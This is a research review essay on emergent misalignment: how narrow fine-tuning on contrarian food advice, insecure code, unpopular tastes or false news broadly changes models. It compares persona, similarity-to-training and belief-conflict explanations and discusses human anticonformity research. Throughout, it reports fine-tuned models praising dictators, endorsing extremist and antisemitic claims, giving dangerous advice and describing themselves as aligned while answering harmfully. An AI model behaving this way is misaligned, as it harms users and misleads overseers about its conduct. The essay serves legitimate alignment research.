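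The food-safety model's replies became more extreme in both political directions. Graham and colleagues used 85 prompts inviting extreme right-wing views and 85 inviting extreme left-wing ones, and scored the replies from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1. The food-safety model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.63 on the right-wing prompts and from 0.11 to 0.60 on the left-wing ones. The country-music model was about as extreme on the right-wing prompts (0.65) but much less extreme on the left-wing ones (0.30). From reading the food-safety model's replies, the researchers concluded that it endorses claims framed as challenges to the mainstream, whichever side they come from.

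Fine-tuning may also have weakened the model's safety training in general. Even the model trained on balanced economics answers had its scores rise to 0.28 on the right-wing prompts and 0.22 on the left-wing ones. But the food-safety model's scores were far higher, which general weakening probably doesn't fully explain.

### Contrarian, sycophantic or damaged?

Graham and colleagues call the food-safety model "dangerously sycophantic", but the delusion test can't show whether it was agreeing with users or rejecting mainstream medicine. The user holds the unorthodox belief in every message, so a sycophantic model and a contrarian one would both endorse it.

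A purely sycophantic model and one that rejects mainstream positions would respond differently to a user who holds the mainstream view. In one example from the paper, a user said that the Protocols of the Elders of Zion, an antisemitic forgery, was fake. The model disagreed, and treated the insistence that the document had been debunked as a reason for suspicion. A purely sycophantic model would have agreed with the user. The researchers selected this single reply, so it can't show how often the model contradicts users who state mainstream views. Pairing each of the 40 messages with one in which the user accepts the medical advice would give a proper estimate.

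The model's error rate on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, also rose from 5.4% to 21.6%, while every other model in the study stayed within a percentage point of the original. Such damage might make a model worse at noticing that a user's premise is false, but on its own it would more likely produce scattered mistakes than a fluent defence of one unorthodox claim after another. The accurate wellness model also pushed back less than the original, though its maths barely changed, so at least some of the effect can occur without this kind of damage.

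A general anti-mainstream disposition best fits the published replies, perhaps with some sycophancy. The training answers replaced official advice with intuition, tradition and "life force", and relied on no single authority. The model's scepticism was also selective. Its distrust of the mainstream account of the Tiananmen Square massacre led it to cite unnamed Chinese friends and suggest that only a few dozen people might have died, a version that would suit the Chinese government.

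### Sports teams and fruit

Narrow training doesn't always produce a recognisable ideology. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B to name a favourite sports team, one on 99 examples naming teams from the American South and the other on 98 examples naming teams from coastal states. Terry predicted that the Southern model would become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal, then asked both to rate, from 0 to 9, their support for nine political positions or institutions.

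Both trained models changed in much the same way. The original model had put at least 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, while the trained models spread theirs more widely. Both expressed more support for gun rights, usually a conservative position, and for abortion rights, usually a liberal one. They sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, where the original almost always gave a 9.

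When Terry asked the models to explain such ratings, some replies defended the ratings and others contradicted them. One explanation for a rating of 1 on gay marriage was "Marriage equality is a basic human right". The coastal model explained a rating on abortion with a sentence about anxiety and taco ingredients. Terry suggests that the models may have lost some coherence, or may simply have learned to express opinions, which the original model usually declined to do.

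Terry also trained a model on the opposite preference, which showed that the Southern model's support for gun rights was not evidence that it had adopted Southern politics. Without that comparison, it might have looked like such evidence. Matched comparisons are now more common in this research. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), 12 of the 13 training sets in the main experiments have a counterpart with harmless answers to the same questions.

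Training on country music produced a clear political direction, while training on Southern teams didn't. The reason may be that the music answers covered 100 different questions and often gave reasons, such as a dislike of filthy lyrics, that suggest a particular kind of person. The sports examples repeated one question and answered it with a team name. This explanation is only a guess, because the two studies also used different models.

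An experiment on tribalism tested a more selective habit, favouring people who share the model's preferences. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on about 4,000 examples in which the prompt gave the model a favourite fruit. The training answers agreed with users who liked that fruit and disagreed with users who didn't. The researchers then tested the trained model on philosophy questions and film preferences, and found no significant difference from the original model.

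When three-quarters of the training answers were disagreeable instead of half, the model agreed less often with everyone. It agreed with users who shared its taste in films 69.0% of the time, down from 83.5%, and with other users 67.0% of the time, down from 72.0%.

In a separate version, the training answers helped users who shared the model's taste in fruit and withheld help from those who didn't. This carried over weakly to politics. A model prompted to be a Democrat might claim not to know the answer to a Republican's maths question, but it didn't do this when the prompt only hinted at the user's politics. The researchers judged this by reading replies and didn't measure how often it happened.

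In these results, a general tendency to disagree spread more easily than a rule about whom to favour. This is mild evidence that contrarian training does not produce loyalty to one source by accident, because such loyalty also depends on who is making a claim. The evidence is only mild because the agreement test changed both the subject and the type of preference at once, and the researchers tried only one model.

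### Unpopular taste

Researchers had usually produced emergent misalignment, the broad misalignment that can follow narrow fine-tuning, with harmful examples such as insecure code. A model trained on harmful material, such as dangerous food advice, might be expected to give other dangerous answers. *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (Woodruff, 2025) describes an experiment with a harmless form of dissent, unpopular tastes. Woodruff noticed that misaligned models also tended to express such tastes, and trained a model on them to see whether it became misaligned.

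In each training example, a user asks an open question about art, music or architecture, and the model answers with a preference for something most people dislike, such as out-of-tune recorder solos. Woodruff chose some unpopular preferences and had Claude Sonnet 4 generate more, without asking it for harmful content. After training on these examples, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time when asked the questions from the original research on emergent misalignment.

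Training on popular preferences, expressed in the same contexts and with the same force, caused much less misalignment. Training on unpopular ones still caused it when the answers were longer, milder and more fully explained, and the results held in Qwen2.5-32B. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that used the same kind of data, reports that training on popular preferences caused no emergent misalignment.

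Woodruff concludes that the unpopularity of the preferences caused the effect, but their strangeness could also have caused it. Popular tastes are also more ordinary, so comparing the two can't separate unpopularity from strangeness. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and found misalignment in 5.88% of coherent answers, compared with 4.52% after training on harmless but unusual answers with scatological themes. They treat these rates as a baseline for how much misalignment harmless but unusual data can cause. The measured rate also ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% depending on the judge and the cut-off, so the gap between Woodruff's 15.9% and their 5.88% doesn't mean much.

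The format of the examples also matters. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote Woodruff's examples as code, so that a function returned the model's favourite kind of music. They also converted bad medical advice into code, and insecure code into advice. Across the models and datasets they tested, changing the format while keeping the content cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. In further experiments with harmful training data, misalignment was stronger on questions that the original model represented internally as similar to the training examples, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance from those examples and harmfulness. By this account, contrarian training about tea would probably have the strongest effects on questions that resemble the ones in training.

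Calling the model "misaligned" may also obscure what it learned. A comment on Woodruff's note points out that many harmful answers are also unpopular, such as telling someone who wants to make money quickly to sell fake designer handbags. The model could have learned to be harmful, or just to give answers that most people dislike.

The comment proposes a test using advice that is popular but arguably bad, such as following your passion when choosing a career. A model that had learned to be harmful would recommend this advice, while one that had learned to take unpopular positions would reject it. Rejection would mean that anticonformity had spread from taste to advice, although the majority here is the general public, not experts. Nobody appears to have run this test on Woodruff's models.

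### When the source changes its mind

None of these experiments measured whether a model follows one source when that source changes its position. High agreement with a source isn't enough to show this, because the country-music model matched the AfD on 88.8% of the questionnaire even though its training answers mentioned no parties or policies.

In a smaller experiment with human-written text, Graham and colleagues came closest to training a model on particular sources. They took 147 questions and answers from three right-leaning think tanks (the Tax Foundation, the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute) and 92 from two left-leaning ones, with nearly all the answers copied word for word. GPT-4.1's political lean shifted by −0.07 after training on the right-leaning text and by +0.11 after training on the left-leaning text. The share of highly extreme replies to the provocative prompts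 rose from 0.4% to 24.7% and 5.1%, respectively. But the researchers measured only political lean and extremity, and a model that had learned right-wing economics would give much the same answers as one that had learned to follow the Heritage Foundation.

The reversal test could distinguish them, for example with an announcement that the Heritage Foundation now supports a carbon tax. But the training answers would need to name their source. Otherwise the model would be unlikely to associate the answers with the Heritage Foundation.

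The food-safety model would be an even better candidate, because it already rejects official advice and has no named authority to follow instead. The experimenter could train it on accurate predictions from the Vale Letter about several teas, and then have the newsletter announce that the medical bodies are right about orrel tea. A model loyal to the newsletter would then accept the official advice, while a contrarian one would still reject it, along with the newsletter.

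## Why does narrow training change a model broadly?

Emergent misalignment is related to ideological generalisation but more alarming, and researchers first noticed it when training a model on computer code. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025, with a version published in *Nature* in 2026), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained an unmentioned security hole. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as praising dictators and recommending crimes. The rate of harmful answers depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives it as 20% for eight selected questions and 6% for 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance.

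Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same kind of insecure code, but with requests that gave a legitimate purpose for it, a class on computer security. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The code can't have caused the effect by itself, then, since a stated reason for writing it made such a difference. (Inoculation prompting, a method for limiting this kind of spread, relies on the same idea.)

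Researchers disagree about why training a model on a narrow coding task should affect its answers about dictators. Some think training selects a character for the model. Others think the effects depend only on how similar a question is to the training examples, or that the problem comes from training a model to assert things it doesn't believe. For contrarian training, these explanations give different predictions about which models will change, on which subjects, and whether one source will gain influence.

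### What sort of person would write this?

Under the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, each training example is evidence about the character that the language model is enacting. In one of their examples, a model learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states. A person who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century, so the model's other answers shifted to that period too.

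By Bayes' rule, the odds between two characters after an example are the odds before it, multiplied by how much likelier one character was than the other to give that answer. Suppose a careful programmer leaves an unmentioned security hole in 1 answer out of 100, and a malicious one does so in 50 out of 100. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds of malice by 50. If a teacher has asked for insecure code, both programmers would supply it almost every time, so the odds barely change. This would explain the result of the control experiment.

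Marks and colleagues think the strict version of this view, that fine-tuning only updates the odds between characters, is somewhat too strong for the evidence. They are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour its character explains. They discuss the possibility that training builds a simple mechanism for switching between characters according to which one earns the reward. A model rewarded for dissent might then play a herbalist when asked about tea and a gold investor when asked about inflation, rather than a single dissenter in both cases.

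### Which dissenter?

Now suppose that a developer trains a model on answers that depart from the consensus, and that the model could be enacting any of four characters. One of them is modelled on Ada Vale, the invented publisher of the Vale Letter, who is famous enough to appear often in the pre-training text. If character c starts with probability P(c) and dissents on any one question with probability q(c), then after n dissenting answers its probability is proportional to

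P(c) × q(c)ⁿ.

The table gives the result for ten answers, with invented starting values.

| Character | Probability before training | Chance of dissenting on one question | Probability after 10 dissenting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 90% | 10% | Almost 0% |
| Person who weighs the evidence | 6% | 30% | 0.003% |
| General contrarian | 3.9% | 90% | 97.5% |
| Ada Vale | 0.1% | 90% | 2.5% |

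Ada Vale and the general contrarian both become 25 times as likely as they were, so the contrarian is still 39 times as likely as she is. No number of dissenting answers can change that ratio, because both characters dissent equally often. The person who weighs the evidence now has a probability close to zero, since they would have agreed with the experts on most of the ten questions.

The training would single out Vale only if it included answers that she would give and most other contrarians wouldn't. Suppose she would say in 80% of her answers about orrel tea that it works only before sunrise, and a general contrarian would say so in 5%. Each answer that makes this claim then multiplies her odds by 16. Her probability rises to 29% after one such answer, 87% after two and 99% after three. Graders who read the Vale Letter and prefer its peculiar opinions could easily supply this evidence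 without mentioning her.

Answers in which Vale agrees with the authorities would help too. If she accepts the official advice on salt, an answer that repeats it is strong evidence that the speaker is Vale rather than a general contrarian. Training that rewards dissent penalises such answers, so it would rarely include them.

Even this evidence wouldn't distinguish a character modelled on Vale from a devoted reader who repeats everything she writes, and only the devoted reader is clearly a case of source loyalty. Both would recommend the tea before sunrise and accept the advice on salt. They would differ in how they described themselves, and perhaps in what they did when Vale changed her mind. The character modelled on Vale might adopt her new position or keep the opinions she held in the training text.

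The arithmetic assumes that the ten answers are independent once the character is fixed and that training updates the odds perfectly. Neither assumption holds in real training, so the percentages illustrate the logic but don't predict what a model would do.

### A model that thinks everyone is Hitler

Researchers trained a model on answers that were individually harmless but together matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, and reported that the model took on a Hitler persona. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4.1 version of this model. When asked "Who are you?", it often gave an answer such as the chancellor of Germany, but it was equally likely to answer Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?"

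A model that was playing Hitler wouldn't identify the user as Hitler too. The training had evidently made the name and its associations come up everywhere, which is a cruder change than adopting a character. The same test would be useful for Ada Vale. A model that had taken on her character should identify itself, but not its users, as Vale, and should express her views on subjects the training didn't cover.

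The same study measured how often models contradict themselves. The researchers put 175 questions to each model 20 times, choosing questions with a clear meaning and something at stake, and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the answers into incompatible positions. If pₖ is the share of answers in position k, the spread is

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

and eᴴ is the effective number of positions. An even split between two positions gives exactly 2. Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06. Fine-tuning on narrow data raised H by between 0.10 and 0.85, and a rise of 0.85 multiplies the effective number of positions by about 2.3. When the researchers asked the insecure-code model to describe itself, its 20 answers fell into five incompatible identities.

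The two least coherent models, one of them the insecure-code model, had also lost 16 and 20 points on a school mathematics test, so general damage may explain some of their contradictions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) similarly suggests that fine-tuning can weaken a model's ability to keep characters distinct, as well as change which one it plays. If so, some of the behavior that looks like a new character occurs because the model no longer maintains a stable character.

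### Finding the character inside the network

The best evidence for the persona account comes from experiments that change a model's internal activity directly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a paper from OpenAI, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers trained it on GPT-4o's activity while the model processed ordinary text. Of the 2.1 million features, they picked the roughly 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice, then amplified each one in the original model.

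In ordinary text, one standout feature responded mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several of the other strong features responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice, so the character behind some of the bad answers may be closer to a satirist than a villain.

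The researchers also ran an experiment that closely resembles contrarian training. They used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers about health, law or car maintenance. The grader supplied only a score, so the model had no example of a character to imitate. The models still began to mention other characters in their written reasoning, such as "AntiGPT" and a "bad boy" persona, and did so more often than models rewarded for accurate answers.

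This is some of the best available evidence on what replaces the right answer when training penalises it. The characters the researchers list are stock figures from internet culture, some familiar from attempts to trick chatbots into breaking their rules. None is a particular writer or newsletter. But the researchers weren't looking for attachment to a source, and rewarding a model for errors about car maintenance is unlikely to produce it.

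*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned. In Gemma 3 27B, amplifying one feature associated with a harmful, "uncensored" assistant raised the rate to 62% without any fine-tuning. About a fifth of the features selected as promising could cause misalignment, while randomly chosen features almost never did.

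They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Training a model on text about a character evidently isn't enough to make it act like that character. By analogy, training a model on Ada Vale's articles might change its character much less than training it on assistant replies based on those articles.

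Training on stories can change an assistant's behaviour under some conditions. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking for and giving advice. In 100 of them, the adviser responded to an insult with subtly harmful advice. Afterwards the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one.

Characters that resembled the assistant influenced the model most. When helpful characters often talked about bees and dismissive ones often talked about crows, the model mostly picked up the habit of talking about bees. This may be why Vetter and colleagues' villains had so little effect, although those documents also differed in being written by people. The result also suggests that a courteous columnist would influence an assistant more than an angry one with the same opinions.

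*Story Imprinting* also reports that the model adopted habits and moral beliefs more readily from characters with ties to elite universities. The researchers think this is because the model's picture of the assistant resembles a graduate of such a university. They doubt that the cause is trust in prestigious sources, because in earlier work a source's credibility made no difference to how well models learned implanted facts. They also see the influence of purely human characters as a possible problem for the persona selection model, because the stories contain no AI assistant whose character the training could be revealing.

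### Removing the persona before it forms

Nadaf tested whether Qwen2.5-14B has the relevant structure before any harmful training. The model read the same response twice, once after a description of the response's author as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the author as careful. Only the description changed, so any difference in the model's activity had to come from it. Nadaf repeated this on four subjects, including code and sports, and the differences had a lot in common. The shared part forms a small set of directions in the model's activity, which Nadaf calls a persona subspace.

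Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing this persona subspace from its activity. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

The zero is less impressive because the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. Its score for giving the kind of bad advice in its training data fell from 0.902 to 0.000, so it had no reckless behaviour to generalise to other subjects. Nadaf acknowledges that the procedure may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning was much less effective, cutting misalignment by 36%.

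The persona account doesn't easily explain another result from the same model. Nadaf trained it on the insecure code with and without a stated educational purpose, and stating the purpose didn't reduce misalignment. The insecure-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational versions 4.5% to 8.0%. Nadaf could detect the expected difference only in the first step of training, where the insecure code pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers. The original control result may depend on the model, and Nadaf cites other work in which emergent misalignment largely failed to reproduce in open models.

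Nadaf spread a fixed amount of harmful data over four subjects and found that this made misaligned answers more probable than expected from the separate effects of the four subjects. One version of this comparison reversed on a second measure, which also counted changes in the probability of good answers, and the answers the model wrote were inconclusive. If the effect is real, contrarian training that spreads a little dissent over many subjects could teach a model a more general lesson than the same amount of dissent on one subject.

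### Harm that stays near the training data

Li and colleagues, who showed that rewriting training examples as code weakens their effect, think that talk of personas makes an ordinary kind of generalisation sound mysterious. They took 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena that could plausibly receive a harmful answer. For each prompt x, they measured how far it lay from the training data in the original model:

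distance(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), m).

Here h(x) is the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, m is the average activity over the training prompts, and cos is cosine similarity. The researchers then fine-tuned the model and used GPT-5.4 to score how harmful its answers were.

After fine-tuning, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets, compared with −0.07 before. The distances were calculated without using the fine-tuned models, so they can be used to predict where misalignment will appear.

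The figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 neighbouring prompts before calculating each correlation, which removes much of the noise, and they reported the result for the layer of the network that worked best. Distance therefore predicts the model's behaviour on groups of prompts better than on a single prompt. With the three datasets of bad advice, more open-ended prompts also tended to lie closer to the training data, so distance partly measured how open-ended a prompt was. The insecure-code data didn't have this problem.

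Their argument against personas compares fine-tuned models with models that they prompted to be evil. If fine-tuning produced a general evil character, they reason, both kinds of model should show the same relationship with distance. These are the correlations for four models, using a less selective set of 2,000 prompts:

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Given eight evil answers as examples |
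|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | About 0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

Among the models told to be evil, the correlation is strongly negative in Olmo, about the same as after fine-tuning, and strongly positive in Gemma, so the average of −0.08 doesn't mean there is no relationship. The table shows that fine-tuning and prompting aren't interchangeable. It rules out a complete and uniform switch to an evil character, but not a weaker version of the persona account, in which fine-tuning makes a character more likely and prompts that resemble the training examples elicit it.

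A different experiment, on Olmo, is harder to reconcile with the persona account. If all emergent misalignment came from one character, different training data should cause similar internal changes. Bad medical and bad financial advice did change the model in similar directions (average cosine 0.77), but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised them to 15.28%.

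Nadaf, by contrast, found that separately trained models had changed in much the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90. The two results may be compatible, because all three models in Nadaf's comparison had learned from bad advice, and Li and colleagues also found similar directions for that kind of data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* adds that models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways. For example, some may mostly deceive, while others mostly give dangerous instructions. Several different characters might explain that variety, which a single evil character wouldn't produce.

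### Harmful answers, wholesome self-portrait

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found that whether a model fine-tuned on harmful data describes itself as malicious depends on the dataset. One might expect that self-description from any model that fine-tuning has given a malicious character. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six harmful datasets and repeatedly asked each resulting model which of two AI systems it resembled, one clearly aligned and the other clearly misaligned.

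Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned system 96% to 100% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned one. Yet with ten attempts at each test question, the model trained on bad security advice gave at least one harmful answer to 97% of the questions, and the model trained on bad legal advice did so for 92%.

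The models also differed in which answers they picked as their own. The financial model picked its own reply over a substitute in 99% of cases where that reply was harmful. The insecure-code model picked its own reply in only 14% of cases where it was harmful, but in 97% of cases where it was harmless.

A malicious person can pose as a good one, so these answers don't prove that the models lack a character. But they make the persona account harder to test, because it fits both a model that admits to being harmful and one that denies it. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some data strengthens the traits behind harmful behaviour without strengthening those behind self-description. In a preliminary analysis, the two sets of traits corresponded to nearly unrelated directions in each model's activity. A model given contrarian training could therefore follow the Vale Letter closely while describing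 itself as an independent thinker.

### Asserting what the model doesn't believe

Insecure code and dangerous advice are harmful in themselves. Before their work on news events, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested whether harmless falsehoods would have the same effect. They had Qwen3.6-27B write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, then rewrite each one three times to make it more wrong. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness and trained a separate copy of the model on each level.

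The mildest wrong answer to a trivia question might place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and the most extreme might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. Models trained on the mildest wrong mathematics gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions, compared with over 60% for those trained on the most extreme. The models lost little general ability, so that loss doesn't explain the rise.

The researchers attribute the broad change to a conflict between what a model asserts and what it believes. "Believes" here refers to measurements of the model, not to anything like human conviction. One measurement is the probability the model gives the true answer to a multiple-choice question. After training, the models wrote wrong answers but still gave the true ones more probability when choosing from a list. Misalignment was higher when the original model had found the training answers less believable,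 with correlations above 0.8 in each of the four subjects on the standard test questions.

For the news events, the researchers used a truthfulness probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model treats a statement as true. They calculated

surviving belief = (T − F) / s,

where T is the average probe score for true statements about the event, F is the average for the false statements they had implanted, and s is the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated statements. A positive value means that the truth still ranks higher after the model has learned to deny it. Across the events, surviving belief correlated with misalignment at 0.96, leaving out a false claim about Pluto that caused more misalignment than expected.

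This helps explain why training on answers written from a coherent alternative world did less harm for 11 of the 12 events. Most of the models trained on those answers came to treat the false version as true, so they no longer had to contradict themselves. Belief may not be the only cause, because the coherent answers also differed enough in wording for a simple word-counting classifier to tell the two sets apart. Even when the original belief survived to the same degree, the coherent answers tended to produce less misalignment.

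The experiment that varied how wrong the answers were has a similar weakness, because the most wrong answers are also the silliest. Someone who claims that the Eiffel Tower is floating in the Gulf of Mexico sounds like a joker or a liar, and the persona account relies on clues like that. By contrast, OpenAI's researchers found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. But their models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the grader counted as incoherent instead of misaligned, so the two studies may conflict less than they appear to.

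### When the consensus is something the model believes

If Villegas-Suarez and colleagues are right, the side effects of contrarian training depend on what the model already believes about each question. A model trained to deny that smoking causes lung cancer must contradict a claim that its pre-training data overwhelmingly supports. Much of its original belief would probably survive the training, and the model would probably become more misaligned. A model that has read only a few conflicting studies of orrel tea has little to contradict when it is trained to deny that the tea raises blood pressure.

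Correcting outdated advice might be safer still, if the model has already been trained on the newer evidence and its answers partly reflect it. But the harmful effect doesn't depend on whether a claim is false, so a true correction can also cause it if the model hasn't been trained on the newer trials. Before training on the corrections, a developer could measure how much probability the model gives to each consensus position and supply the newer evidence where that probability is high.

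Screening the training answers for harmful content would not be an adequate substitute. Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe text, flagged most of the openly harmful medical and financial advice but at most 2.2% of the answers in any false news dataset. Contrarian answers about tea would presumably go unflagged too.

The researchers tested only Qwen and Gemma models, and only fine-tuning on example answers. Reinforcement learning could have different effects, because the model chooses its own dissenting answers. If several are available, it might choose one it finds fairly believable, which would reduce the conflict. It couldn't do this on a yes-or-no question with a well-established answer, because there is only one dissenting answer.

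A developer could also reduce the conflict by training the model on a coherent account of why the experts are wrong. The evidence from the news events suggests that this should cause less misalignment, because the model would come to believe the account. If the account is false, the model would behave well but be sincerely mistaken, and standard tests for misalignment would be unlikely to detect this.

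### Where the explanations collide

The distance account predicts where misalignment will appear well, but not how much. The wrong mathematics answers at all five levels were for questions from the same pool, so their distance from the test questions should have been about the same. Yet misalignment rose from 4% to over 60%. Something about the answers has to explain the difference, whether it is the model's disbelief in them or the sort of person they suggest.

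Disbelief can't explain the results on taste. Neither a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos nor a preference for country music is false, but training on each of them changed answers on other subjects. The persona account easily explains these results, because taste is evidence about a person. The results from the two versions of the false news events are harder to explain this way. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured both sets of training answers against eight persona vectors, which are patterns of activity associated with traits such as dishonesty. The two sets looked alike on all eight, even though one caused more misalignment. The relevant trait may not have been among the eight, but an account that can always appeal to another trait is difficult to refute.

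The food-safety model from the previous section became almost as credulous about history as about health. That looks more like a change of character, since the distance account would seem to predict a bigger difference between the two subjects. The distance account could still explain the result, because questions on different subjects can be close in the model's internal representation if they share a form, such as a user asking whether an official claim is true. Measuring those distances would be a fairly easy way to test the two explanations against each other, but nobody appears to have done it.

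The explanations probably describe different parts of the same process. The model's disbelief and the character that the answers imply could both affect how strongly training changes the model, while similarity affects which questions show the change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that researchers have supported each account with different data, models and training methods, so the existing studies can't settle which is right.

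### Which of them predicts loyalty to one source?

None of the three accounts predicts that rewarding dissent will, by itself, make a model loyal to one source. The distance account predicts more dissent on questions like those in training. It predicts deference to the Vale Letter only if the training examples already involved following it. The disbelief account predicts that a model trained to deny what it believes will become more dishonest and overconfident, but not that it will favor a particular writer.

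The persona account comes closest to explaining loyalty to one source, because a character can be a follower. The pre-training text must contain many devoted readers of particular newsletters, and training could make such a character more likely. But general contrarians are far more common in that text, so the training would have to favour a Vale reader specifically, for example through graders who reward Vale's peculiar opinions or training answers that cite her approvingly. If the training only favours dissent, the account predicts a general contrarian, much like the food-safety model.

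Narrow training can also change a model less directly, through its beliefs. A model trained to deny the consensus could reduce the resulting conflict by adopting a coherent story in which the experts are wrong, and a prolific source could readily supply one. If the Vale Letter offers the most complete story about tea, a developer who wants to avoid misalignment might choose it as training material for that reason alone. The model could then come to believe much of what the newsletter had already published without becoming loyal to the newsletter itself.

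## What do people rely on once they reject the majority view?

Someone who stops trusting official health advice still has to decide what to eat and which medicines to take. Since the 1930s, psychologists and political scientists have studied whom people follow when they break with a majority. Their findings can suggest what to look for in a model trained to reject the consensus, but they can't establish what the model will do, because people want friends and status as well as correct answers.

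### Why a rebel needs a majority

The psychologist Richard Willis distinguished independent people, who give the majority's view no weight, from anticonformists, who oppose it. Around 1960, most researchers placed people on a single line from conformity to its opposite, which Willis thought couldn't separate the two groups. *An Experimental Study of Three Response Modes in Social Influence Situations* (Willis and Hollander, 1963) describes both pure conformity and pure anticonformity as "pure dependence behavior".

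The table shows why, using the example of three people who form a first opinion on whether orrel tea shortens colds, hear the majority view, and then give a final answer.

| First opinion | Majority's opinion | Conformist's answer | Anticonformist's answer | Independent person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
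| No | No | No | Yes | No |

Anyone who knows the majority's opinion can predict what the conformist and the anticonformist will answer, without knowing what either of them thought at first. The independent person's answer depends only on their first opinion. The anticonformist and the independent person give different answers only when the majority agrees with their first opinion. In the two middle rows, the majority disagrees with it and they give the same answer, so you can't tell from a single act of dissent which of the two someone is. *Generalized Independence in the q-Voter Model* illustrates this with a volunteer who chooses A after a whole group has recommended B.

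Willis and Hollander built this into their scoring. Suppose a person answers many yes-or-no questions, sees a partner's answers and can then revise. Let c be the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the partner's answer, and a the share of agreements in which the person switches away from it. The two scores are

net conformity = c − a,

independence = (1 − a)(1 − c).

A pure conformist scores 1 and 0, a pure anticonformist −1 and 0, and an independent person 0 and 1. Measuring independence by 1 − c, the share of disagreements in which people keep their own answer, would also give a pure anticonformist the maximum score, because they always keep their answer when the partner disagrees. A test that counted only how often a model resists the consensus would likewise mistake anticonformity for independence.

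In the experiment, 36 students judged whether 100 lines were longer or shorter than a stated length. Every line matched its stated length exactly, and the experimenters made up both the partner's answers and the "correct" ones. For a third of the students, the partner seemed to be right 90% of the time. Another third seemed to be right 90% of the time themselves. The rest competed for points with a partner who seemed to be right only 10% of the time.

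Over the last 20 judgements, net conformity averaged 0.60 in the group with the reliable partner and −0.30 in the group with the unreliable one. Independence reached 0.96 among the students who seemed to be right themselves. Four of the 12 students with the unreliable partner later called that partner "extremely helpful". Their net conformity over the whole experiment averaged −0.58, while the other eight averaged slightly above zero. The four had apparently worked out that they could answer a yes-or-no question by reversing the answer of someone who is nearly always wrong. Anticonformity can therefore be a sensible use of evidence as long as the other party keeps being wrong. The experimenters also varied the instructions and the rewards, so we can't tell how much the partner's record mattered on its own.

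*Proposal of a Double Diamond Model of Social Response* (Nail, Di Domenico and MacDonald, 2013) combines 11 earlier models, including Willis's, and separates what people say in public from what they think in private. Conforming in both is conversion, and conforming only in public is compliance. Anticonformity divides in the same way. In Solomon Asch's experiments, volunteers matched the lengths of lines after a group had given a wrong answer. Their error rate was 36.7% when they answered in public and 12.5% when they answered privately, so most of that conformity was compliance. Something roughly similar can happen in language models. After training on false news, some models denied an event in their answers while their internal activity still ranked the truth higher.

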